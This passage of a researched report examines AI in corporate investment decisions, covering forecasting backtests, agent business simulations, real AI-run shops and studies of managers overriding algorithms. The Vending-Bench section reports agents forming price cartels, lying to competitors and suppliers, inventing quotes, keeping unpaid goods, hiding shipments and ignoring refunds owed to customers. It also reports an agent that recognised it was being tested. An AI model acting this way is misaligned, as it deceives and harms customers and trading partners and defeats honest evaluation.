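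Newer programs have higher reported scores. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence applications in clinical trial risk assessment* lists three results with an AUC of about 0.92 for predicting whether a trial phase succeeds, but warns that differences in tasks, measures and data make the programs hard to compare. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* gives an F1 score of 0.847 in phase 3 for a program called HINT. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that come true with the share of real successes that the program finds. If 70 percent of trials succeed, a program that always predicts success gets an F1 of 0.82.

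### Directors

Directors vote on a company's largest investments, so a poor choice of director can affect the whole portfolio. In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021) trained several programs on data about independent directors who joined listed American companies between 2000 and 2011, and tested them on appointments from 2012 to 2014. The programs predicted how much shareholder support a director would get over three years, relative to the other directors up for re-election.

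Erel and colleagues could not observe how a rejected candidate would have done at the company. For each appointment, they instead looked at directors who had joined smaller companies nearby at about the same time, and used the support those directors received there as an estimate. The tenth of directors predicted to do worst ranked on average at the 23rd percentile among these alternatives, and the tenth predicted to do best ranked at the 80th. Ordinary linear regression did not distinguish between the two groups.

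The programs predict how popular directors will be with shareholders. Average support is around 95 percent and almost every director wins, so the test depends on small differences between large majorities. Erel and colleagues cite research that links these differences to later dismissals and pay, and they found that the predictions also match share-price reactions to new appointments. These results do not show that boards chosen with the programs' help would fund better projects, and Erel and colleagues present the programs as a complement to human judgment.

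### Rejected projects, changing conditions and leaked answers

A company knows how its funded projects turned out, but seldom knows what its rejected ones would have earned. Suppose 100 proposals have identical figures in the file, and the committee funds 40 of them because it has heard that a supermarket will place an order. Of the 40 funded projects, 80 percent succeed, but only 30 percent of the other 60 would have succeeded. A program that learns from the funded projects will predict an 80 percent success rate for all 100. If the company follows that prediction and funds them all, 50 will fail instead of the expected 20.

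Lyonnet and Stern reduce this problem by predicting revenue, which tax records show for every company, whether or not an investor backed it. They still cannot observe what an overlooked company would have earned with venture capital. Their comparison assumes that investors' involvement would not have seriously harmed such a company, which seems reasonable.

The drug data are harder to correct. Siah and colleagues count a drug as a failure if its developer stopped work on it, even if the reason was a change of strategy. A program trained on these records therefore predicts partly whether a drug works and partly whether its developer will abandon it. If a company cancels a drug because of a low forecast, the cancellation counts as a failure and the forecast appears correct. A company can limit this problem by funding a few small proposals that the program rates poorly and recording the results,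 though few boards would fund a $10 million production line this way.

Conditions also change between training and use. In the Novartis data, the approval rate fell from 12.4 percent in the training cases to 9.3 percent in the test cases, partly because of the quick failures at the end of the period. Bissoto found that start-up outcomes had become less predictable in recent years and suggested that investors' own use of these methods may have contributed. If several funds use similar programs to find the same neglected companies, those companies stop being neglected and their prices rise. Lo and colleagues, however, found that their predictions improved over time as more and better data became available.

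Language models add another kind of leakage. The gradient-boosting programs in the French, American and Novartis tests learned only from the data that researchers gave them. A language model has also learned from a large amount of other text, which may include news reports of how a 2019 acquisition ended. If an analyst gives it only documents from 2019 and asks it to judge that acquisition, a good answer may come from its training data instead of analysis. Splitting the cases by date does not solve this, because the analyst does not control the developer's training data.

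Removing names from the documents helps less for a famous merger than for a production line that no newspaper covered, because the model may identify the merger from its size and industry. Analysts can compare the model's accuracy on outcomes from before and after the end of its training data. A sharp drop suggests that the model had memorised earlier outcomes, though the later cases may also be harder. Testing only on outcomes that emerged after training ended best avoids this problem. That works for next quarter's sales, but the results of an acquisition may take five years to become clear, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model.

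### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Even a program with none of these faults will disappoint a company that always picks the highest estimate. Suppose the food group has ten projects that are each truly worth $10 million, and the program's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $5 million. The highest of ten such estimates will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high:

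$10 million + 1.54 × $5 million = $17.7 million

The committee funds a project that seems to be worth $17.7 million but turns out to be worth $10 million, even though nobody inflated a forecast. If the program's error were half as large, the highest estimate would be about $13.8 million. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people should expect this disappointment whenever they choose by uncertain estimates and take them at face value.

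The disappointment grows with the number of options. Among 100 such projects, the highest estimate would be about $22.5 million, and still $16.3 million with half the error. A company that uses software to compare many more proposals can therefore expect more disappointment per project unless the estimates also become much more accurate.

In this example the choice does no harm, since all the projects are equally good. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) also covers three options whose true values differ by equal steps. The original paper understated the disappointment because of an error in its simulation. The table gives some of the corrected results, with the steps and the disappointment measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

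| Step between true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 percent | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73 percent | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92 percent | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98 percent | 0.07 |

If the estimates have an error of $5 million and the projects differ by $5 million, the committee chooses the best project 73 percent of the time but still expects, on average, $2.7 million too much from its choice. A disappointing result is therefore weak evidence that the program ranked the projects badly.

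Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind, and to move uncertain estimates further. In the simplest case:

adjusted value = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here m is the average true value of such projects, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and s is the standard deviation of the estimation error. If m is $10 million and τ is $5 million, a new product with an estimate of $16 million and an s of $10 million gets a weight of 0.2 and an adjusted value of $11.2 million. An extension of an existing product with an estimate of $14 million and an s of $2.5 million gets a weight of 0.8 and an adjusted value of $13.2 million, so it moves ahead of the new product. The high required rates of return that many finance chiefs use penalise both projects regardless of the quality of the evidence.

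Finding m, τ and s is difficult and requires a record of past forecasts and results. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a paper from a year after Smith and Winkler's that uses the same general approach, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the spread of true values from a whole group of cases. A typical headquarters, with twenty proposals a year and few audits afterwards, would have only a rough idea of all three numbers.

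Choosing between forecasting programs causes the same disappointment, because the best test score is probably due partly to luck. Novartis received about 3,000 submissions and gave the teams running scores on half of the test data. The final scores on all the data were almost identical, which Siah and colleagues took as a sign that the teams had not tuned their programs to the test. This was a fairly weak check, because the final data included the half on which the teams had already seen their scores.

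### Risk across the portfolio

Vendors and managers often claim that better forecasts reduce risk. If a company puts equal amounts into n projects, each with a standard deviation of return σ and each pair with a correlation ρ, the variance of the portfolio's return is

σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The first term shrinks as the company adds projects, but the second approaches ρ and stays there. With σ at 20 percent, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is:

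| Correlation between projects | 1 project | 10 projects | 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 6.3 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 0.2 | 20 percent | 10.6 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 20 percent | 14.8 percent | 14.2 percent |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten projects to 100 removes almost no risk.

A forecasting error shared across projects, such as the same wrong energy price, acts like a higher correlation between them. If ten division managers each estimate the price, their errors partly cancel out, but a single program that underestimates it leads the company to fill its portfolio with projects that use a lot of energy.

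Suppose the program is more accurate than the managers on each project, lowering σ from 20 to 15 percent, but its common assumptions raise ρ from 0.2 to 0.5. The risk of a ten-project portfolio then rises from 10.6 to 11.1 percent. If the correlation had stayed at 0.2, the risk would have fallen to 7.9 percent. The managers' mistakes may also be strongly correlated, especially if they all use the same outlook from headquarters. In that case the program adds little shared error, and its greater accuracy reduces risk.

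The venture capital tests leave this claim largely unexamined. Lyonnet and Stern do not use the usual measures of portfolio risk, because venture investors seek a few very large successes rather than spreading their money to keep results steady. Bissoto's models put less money into failing companies, but a portfolio with fewer failures can still lose more in a bad year if those failures happen at the same time. The main French test covers companies founded in a single year, which all faced the same economic conditions at the same age, so it cannot show how much such a portfolio's results would vary from year to year.

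## Simulated and real businesses run by AI agents

Backtests evaluate decisions one at a time, such as whether to fund a start-up. In a running business, each decision changes the options for the next, so an agent that overspends in March has less cash in April. Researchers study these sequences of decisions in simulated companies, which they can restart as often as they like, and in small real businesses, where they do not control the customers.

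### Keeping a lender solvent in EnterpriseArena

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which a language model acts as finance chief of a consumer lending company. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. The model makes one decision a month for eleven years. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

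Each month the model can make up to 20 tool calls to check the cash balance, read internal records, study market data or run a cash-flow forecast on its own assumptions. It then chooses between closing the books, raising funds and waiting. Closing the books produces accurate accounts but uses up the month, so the model has to put off raising funds to get them.

When a funding request succeeds, the company receives between 70 and 100 percent of the amount it asked for, or 85 percent on average. A $10 million request with a 50 percent chance of success therefore yields, on average,

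$10 million × 0.5 × 0.85 = $4.25 million

When the company requests money, it gets nothing half the time and between $7 million and $10 million otherwise. The money arrives after one to six months, with each delay equally likely. If the company has enough cash for four months, a delay of five or six months is too long, so a single request has only a one-in-three chance of saving it.

The chance of raising money depends on the market and on the company's past. Each successful share issue multiplies the chance of the next one by 0.75, so a chance of 50 percent falls to 28 percent after two successes. Loans become harder to get once debt exceeds half of equity, and impossible at about 1.17 times equity. A good finance chief therefore raises money well before the company needs it. The simulated economy follows real data from 2015 to 2025 with the dates removed. Most failed runs ended between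 months 40 and 60, when conditions turned bad.

Han and colleagues tested eleven models, usually in five runs each, and report that the simulated company survived in 16 percent of runs. That figure matches the average for the ten models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Including Gemini, whose company survived in half its runs, raises the average to 19 percent. With five of the models, the company never survived. Two finance professionals also played the simulation, and the company survived for both.

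| Finance chief | Runs survived | Average score | Average funds raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100 percent | $152.2 million | $207.1 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80 percent | $78.8 million | $92.4 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 percent | $26.1 million | $61.9 million |
| GLM-5 | 20 percent | $29.2 million | $73.0 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 percent | $16.0 million | $25.9 million |
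| GPT-5.4 | 0 percent | $0 | $1.7 million |

The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was one of the smallest. It has 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and beat a version with 397 billion. Each had only five runs, so this is weak evidence that the smaller one is better. If the two were equally good, the small model would still get at least four of their combined five survivals by chance about one time in ten.

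The records of failed runs are more informative. In its first month, GPT-5.4 noted that growth in lending had used up $52.1 million over the previous year. It then ran a forecast on the default assumptions, which showed cash rising to $30.6 million, and decided to wait, as it did in each of the next 26 months. By month 27, cash had fallen to $34.4 million from a peak of $40.3 million, but the model relied on the previous month's figure and concluded that it did not need to raise money. Qwen3.5-397B instead ran forecast after forecast, almost never closed the books, and put off raising funds until the cash was nearly gone.

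The professionals closed the books in 94 percent of months and asked for money only four or five times, mostly early on. The comparison with the models favours them in two ways. The simulation erased each model's conversation every month, leaving it only its own notes. The two experts who checked the simulation's finances also had the same years of experience as the two professionals who played it, which suggests that the professionals were the same people and already knew its rules.

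The scores also need care. The formula is

score = 5 × revenue of the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 × tool calls

The score subtracts neither debt nor the money that shareholders have put in, so a company can increase it by raising funds and leaving them in the bank. Cash made up about $137 million of the professionals' average score, after they had raised $207 million, and an investor would be unlikely to count that as growth. Survival is a better measure, but a simple program that closed the books most months and raised money early might also survive. Han and colleagues compare the models only with people, not with such a program.

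### Moving capital between business units in CEO-Bench

The lender in EnterpriseArena has a single business and no projects to choose between. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to portfolio management with CEO-Bench, a set of 13 scenarios about seven invented companies with three to five business units each. The model receives the company's finances, figures for each unit, earlier allocations and limits such as a minimum share for each unit. It also receives conflicting advice from executives in charge of finance, technology, operations and marketing. It must then decide how much capital to move, from which units and to which, and explain why.

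Fixed rules score the plan on whether it reconciles the advisers' views, sizes the shift to suit the company's condition, accounts for earlier allocations, and stays within the limits. In most scenarios, several kinds of plan are acceptable.

In one scenario, a company has heavy debts and enough cash for 8.2 months, while the market for its platform unit is growing fast. The marketing chief wants to move 20 to 25 percent of capital to the platform. The finance chief warns that a large shift could make lenders review their loans, and the technology chief thinks the platform cannot yet absorb more than 6 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12 percent and scored 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the marketing chief's advice, moved 21 percent and scored 54. Nemotron-9B moved 6 percent and scored 61.

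Gemma-4-27B scored 82 by moving 14 percent from two other units to the platform, more than twice the technology chief's limit. Nemotron-9B made a smaller shift and scored 21 points lower. The scores therefore depend heavily on how large a shift Dai and colleagues consider suitable. They justify rewarding boldness partly by citing McKinsey research on 1,600 firms, which found that companies that moved more capital between units created more value. Those companies may have moved more capital because they had more good places to invest it.

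A second scenario tests whether a model will reverse an earlier decision. The company has been investing in a growth unit when a shock shrinks that unit's market by 35 percent. Qwen-Plus moved 22 percent of capital and scored 88. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 3 percent, on the argument that the unit still had long-term potential, and scored 35.

| Model | Overall score | Valid plans, of 13 | Shift too timid | Money to the wrong units | Inconsistent with history |
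|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-27B | 73.9 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.9 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen-Plus | 67.2 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65.8 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Nemotron-9B | 63.9 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Timid shifts were the most common failure, with 21 cases in 65 plans. Only five plans broke the written limits, so a company that checked agents' plans only against those limits would have let most of the poor ones through.

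Dai and colleagues also report that models that engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively. The averages offer little support for this, because the two models that score best on reconciling advice also score best on boldness.

The ranking is fragile because each model ran only once per scenario, and a 26-point change in a single scenario would erase the gap between first and second place. One model also played all the roles, writing the advisers' views and then choosing between them, so the test does not show how a model would handle advisers who argue back or hide things. All five models were small or old when the paper appeared in June 2026, although Dai and colleagues call them "frontier" models, so the results do not show what the strongest current systems can do. CEO-Bench also has no human scores for comparison.

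Allen and McDonald (2026, *Strategy Science*) tested language models on business strategy simulations. Dai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that the models write coherent strategies but struggle to adapt to change, respond to competitors and set themselves apart from them. In a 2024 Cambridge exercise, GPT-4o ran a simulated car company, but models have changed so much since then that the exercise is mainly of historical interest.

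### A vending machine for a year

The best record of progress comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, pays for deliveries, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

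Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, made this second version harsher after running real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models, each with six runs:

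| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

In February the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged about $8,000, so the top score nearly doubled in seven months. The strongest models work steadily all year and find cheap supplies by haggling or switching suppliers. GPT-5.4's long inactivity in EnterpriseArena may therefore be a weakness that newer models have partly overcome. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the leading score.

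Newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, did worse. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the research paper about it, including how the simulation sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and complaints as exam questions, placed orders too small for the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly, and came 12th. Leaked answers usually raise a model's score in a backtest, but here the leak seems to have made the agent behave less like a shopkeeper, so the score may understate how well it would run a real machine.

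### False quotes and price cartels

The agent in Vending-Bench 2 receives instructions that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs also runs an arena version in which several agents operate vending machines at the same location and can write to one another. The two versions show what agents do when a company gives them a single financial target and does not penalize them for how they reach it.

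Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied it.

In July 2026 three newer models competed in the arena. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5 lost all its water sales overnight and matched the price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to punish Opus 5.

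A member of a price cartel can gain by undercutting the others. Suppose two machines each sell 20 bottles a day at $2.15 and earn $13 each. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it earns $25.60 while the other earns nothing. Once the other matches the price, each earns $12.80, only 20 cents less than before, but the cartel's members no longer trust one another.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also invented cheaper quotes to use against suppliers, started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors discounts if they kept to its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model once noted that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed similar schemes.

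Opus 5 also ignored customers who were owed refunds. It paid out $8.54 over six arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same six runs, refunds cost Sol about $109 a run, or 1.5 percent of the average balance of about $7,400 that TechFeed reports for Sol. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A real company would lose customers that way, but the simulated bank balance didn't include that loss, much as the incomplete objective in the earlier example left out $5 million in costs.

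Misconduct has not reliably raised earnings. Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*, a summary of Andon Labs' posts, reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the arena without deception. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception in Opus 4.8 and fewer cartels than before, but also lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded, yet still earned less than Opus 4.7. The model refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm, but cautions against reading too much into one test.

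In the latest results, from September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 formed no cartels, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

These are mostly anecdotes from a handful of runs, and the models in the July arena knew they were in a simulation, so they might have treated cheating as part of a game. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that these models can. TechFeed notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models. Anthropic measured this in standard audits, so a company that plans to give an agent a profit target should also test it under that target.

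### Project Vend

Andon Labs and Anthropic had earlier tested less capable models on a real vending machine. In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius, built on Claude, ran a machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office that sold custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the machine lost money at first, that staff talked the agent into steep discounts, and that the agent claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

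By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines, over 500 users and more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is about $2,000 in sales per machine, before subtracting the cost of the goods.

In December 2025 Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal put a vending machine in the newspaper's office, with one AI agent to run it and a second to act as chief executive. The business started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

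The second agent did not prevent any of this. Both agents ran on Claude, so the same arguments may well have worked on both. Simulated customers in Vending-Bench 2 demand refunds, but the journalists were looking for any way to get free goods. A company's suppliers and customers have the same incentive on a larger scale.

### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Under the five degrees of delegation, Luna counts as an agent that acts alone within a mandate, although its owners can step in.

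Luna chose the name, the interior and the goods, found painters, and hired two employees after interviews. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it did not tell applicants at the outset that an AI would be their boss, and that it failed to schedule anyone for opening day. One employee agreed to come in at the last minute. Luna also ordered too many kinds of scented candles.

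People did the work that an agent could not do or did badly, such as signing the lease and helping with permits. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so if Luna cancels a shift, people sort out the wages. The founders told reporters that they did not expect the shop to make much money.

The shop was about $13,000 down at an early count, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is $250 a day, so this estimate looks low if the $500 means sales that must also pay for wages and stock. In September an SFGate reporter found no customers and a business that was losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

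In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had lost track of its own lateness policy and needed a reminder first. Many human managers would have acted sooner. The case shows that an agent can write a rule and then fail to apply it for weeks, which matters for any company that relies on an agent's written policies as a safeguard. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thinks the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The publicity may attract visitors whom an ordinary shop would not get, so even a profit would be hard to interpret.

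Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and authority over its operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the first two weeks favorably. Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 kronor and says Mona lost money on an event to gain exposure. Judging whether the café was a success would also require its rent, wage and ingredient costs.

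### Agents that start or take over a company

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. The 15 businesses on its page, including Same Day Funeral Programs and Santa Picked Up, have all lost money, between $18 and $503 each and $2,742 in total. Ten have made no sales, and the other five have made 12 between them.

Most new businesses run by people also begin with losses, and these are tiny. But the contrast is large with the simulated vending machine, where demand exists from the first day and the agent only has to serve it. Here the agent has to find something that strangers want to buy, which is much closer to the choice a company faces when it funds a new product.

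Skyfall AI plans to avoid that difficulty by buying a business that already has customers. The start-up, whose founders earlier sold the AI company Maluuba to Microsoft, announced in July 2026 that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that its AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall aims to double revenue within six months of the purchase, so the deadline would be January 2027 at the earliest. It also promises to publish its failures.

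Revenue is a poor target for this purpose. Suppose the company sells $500,000 of goods in six months at a gross margin of 40 percent, and the AI doubles its sales by spending another $300,000 on advertising. Gross profit rises by $200,000, but after paying for the advertising the company is $100,000 worse off. Skyfall would learn more by setting a profit target in advance and comparing the company with similar ones it did not buy.

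### From a vending machine to a large company

Simulations are best at exposing faults cheaply. If an agent lets a simulated lender run out of cash when the agent could still raise more, a company has good reason not to let that agent manage its treasury. The next model may not have the same fault, so the company has to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

A good result supports a much weaker conclusion, especially about rare disasters. An agent that fails in 45 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of surviving five in a row, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, testers would need 299 runs without a failure. A live shop produces only one run, in real time. Simulations can produce that many, although each simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages.

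Running a larger company is also a different task because results take longer to appear and managers may inflate forecasts to protect their budgets. EnterpriseArena has no board or department heads, and CEO-Bench's advisers have no budgets of their own, so neither tests how an agent handles inflated forecasts. The newsroom trial suggests that agents can be easy to exploit once people have a reason to try, but a trial involving $1,000 of snacks doesn't show how well an agent would resist a division manager who wants $10 million.

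Human help also complicates the live trials. An agent that replaces a shop manager on $6,000 a month would save nothing if engineers who cost $100 an hour spent 60 hours a month handling permits and wages and fixing its mistakes. The reports on Andon Market list the kinds of help but not the hours, so readers cannot work out what the agent saves.

A large company could run a better experiment than any of these. If the food group owned 60 similar cafés, it could randomly assign 30 of them to an agent, which would manage stock and staffing for a year under the same spending limits as the human managers of the other 30. The group would record profit, staff turnover, complaints and every hour of human help. This would measure the agent's effect on cafés fairly well, but it would be little help in judging whether the agent should decide to sell the cafés and put the money into frozen meals.

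## Experiments on managers who follow or override algorithms

The agents in the simulations and trial shops mostly acted alone. In many companies, a manager still reviews the system's recommendation and can change it, on the theory that the manager will catch what the system misses. In experiments, this review helped when the manager knew something the system didn't and could tell when it mattered, but otherwise it often cost money.

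### Merchants who kept slow-selling car parts

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) compared following software with letting merchants override it at a chain of car-parts stores. The software picked out products that individual stores should stop stocking, and the merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15 percent of the stores and let the merchants decide in the rest.

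The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. The detailed results imply that the average gain on a growing product was roughly three times the average loss on one of the others, but growing products were a small minority. A new part has a short sales record, so a merchant who knows which cars are coming in for repair may well have information that the software lacks, whereas the record of a part that has sold for ten years already reflects most of what the merchant knows.

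Suppose the software recommends dropping 100 products, of which 10 are growing. Keeping a growing product earns $3, and keeping any other loses $1. The company loses $60 if merchants keep all 100, but gains $30 if it lets them keep only the growing ones. A company can therefore limit overrides to cases where merchants improve on the software's decisions, if it can identify those cases in advance. The trial covered only products that the software recommended removing, so it did not test how well merchants spot products that the software never assessed.

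### Price cuts at Zara

The Spanish fashion retailer Zara developed a system that recommends prices for its end-of-season sales. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes a controlled trial in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores in 2008. The system raised sale revenue by 5.8 percent, and Zara extended it to other countries, leaving the final price to a manager for each country. The company paid these managers in proportion to revenue and assumed that they would follow the recommendations.

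Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how Zara's managers responded to a system's recommended prices over seven sales seasons from 2010 to 2013. In the first season, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61.0 percent of the recommended prices, and managers of franchise countries accepted 46.4 percent. When managers rejected a recommended price, they usually set a lower one. The system's median recommended price cut in a given week was zero, while the median cut that managers made was about 20 percent.

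Before the system was introduced, managers cut prices whenever the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. They also merged price levels to reduce the number of decisions. Selling out is a poor guide to revenue. If a store has 100 coats and can sell 60 at €50 or 90 at €30, the higher price leaves 40 coats unsold but brings in €3,000, compared with €2,700 at the lower price. The managers' screens showed stock and speed of sale prominently, and the managers kept to their old rule. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week the stock would last raised the probability of a deviation by 0.9 percentage points.

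Each additional price level to manage made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate from the system's recommendations and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely, although the franchise result is statistically weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that, when they had more work, managers of Zara's own stores fell back on the old rule, while franchise managers left the harder problems to the system.

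Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added the measure that the system was maximising, sale revenue as a share of the stock's full-price value, with no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier, and acceptance among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 points relative to the other managers. Acceptance rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Part of that pattern may be chance, since extreme groups tend to move back towards the average. Zara also made each change for everyone at once, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial.

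Revenue rose along with acceptance, but nobody measured what each override cost. The 2008 trial is still the better evidence that the system's prices earn more. Zara's managers plainly had control, since they rejected the system's price and set another in a large share of cases. Acceptance is harder to interpret, because managers who take the recommended price may have had the same price in mind, may have changed their minds for good reasons, or may not have examined the recommendation. A company could separate these cases by asking managers for their own price before showing them the recommendation.

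Managers may also leave new authority unused at first. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority over prices, but they did not begin to use it until two months later. They then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Psychologists describe two errors people make when deciding whether to follow an algorithm. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the person. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough.

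Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. People seemed to hold mistakes against the algorithm more than against a person. This is a serious problem for any forecasting program, because even a very good one is often wrong. A manager who sees a system misjudge 30 of 100 proposals may come to distrust it without considering that he would have misjudged 40 himself.

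Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca review research finding that people are more averse to algorithms when outcomes are more uncertain or the task seems subjective, and less averse when they can make small changes to the algorithm's answer. Funding a new product is both uncertain and partly a matter of taste, so investment committees are likely to show this aversion. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding an inventory system more than 80 percent of the time after a year.

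In other experiments, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the algorithm was wrong. A heavy workload encourages this reliance, as it may have done among Zara's franchise managers. So does a lack of feedback, because reviewers who never learn how the decisions turned out don't see the errors. The same manager may reject a sales forecast because last month's was badly wrong, then approve 200 routine orders without opening them.

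Training managers to trust a system reduces their aversion to it, but also makes them less likely to question its mistakes. The share of recommendations they accept is therefore a poor target. It would be more useful to measure how often they reject bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones.

### The pair against the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that tasks with different scoring can be compared.

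On average, combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from a single study, two of which show the contrast clearly:

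| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 percent | 55 percent | 69 percent |
| Identifying birds | 73 percent | 81 percent | 90 percent |

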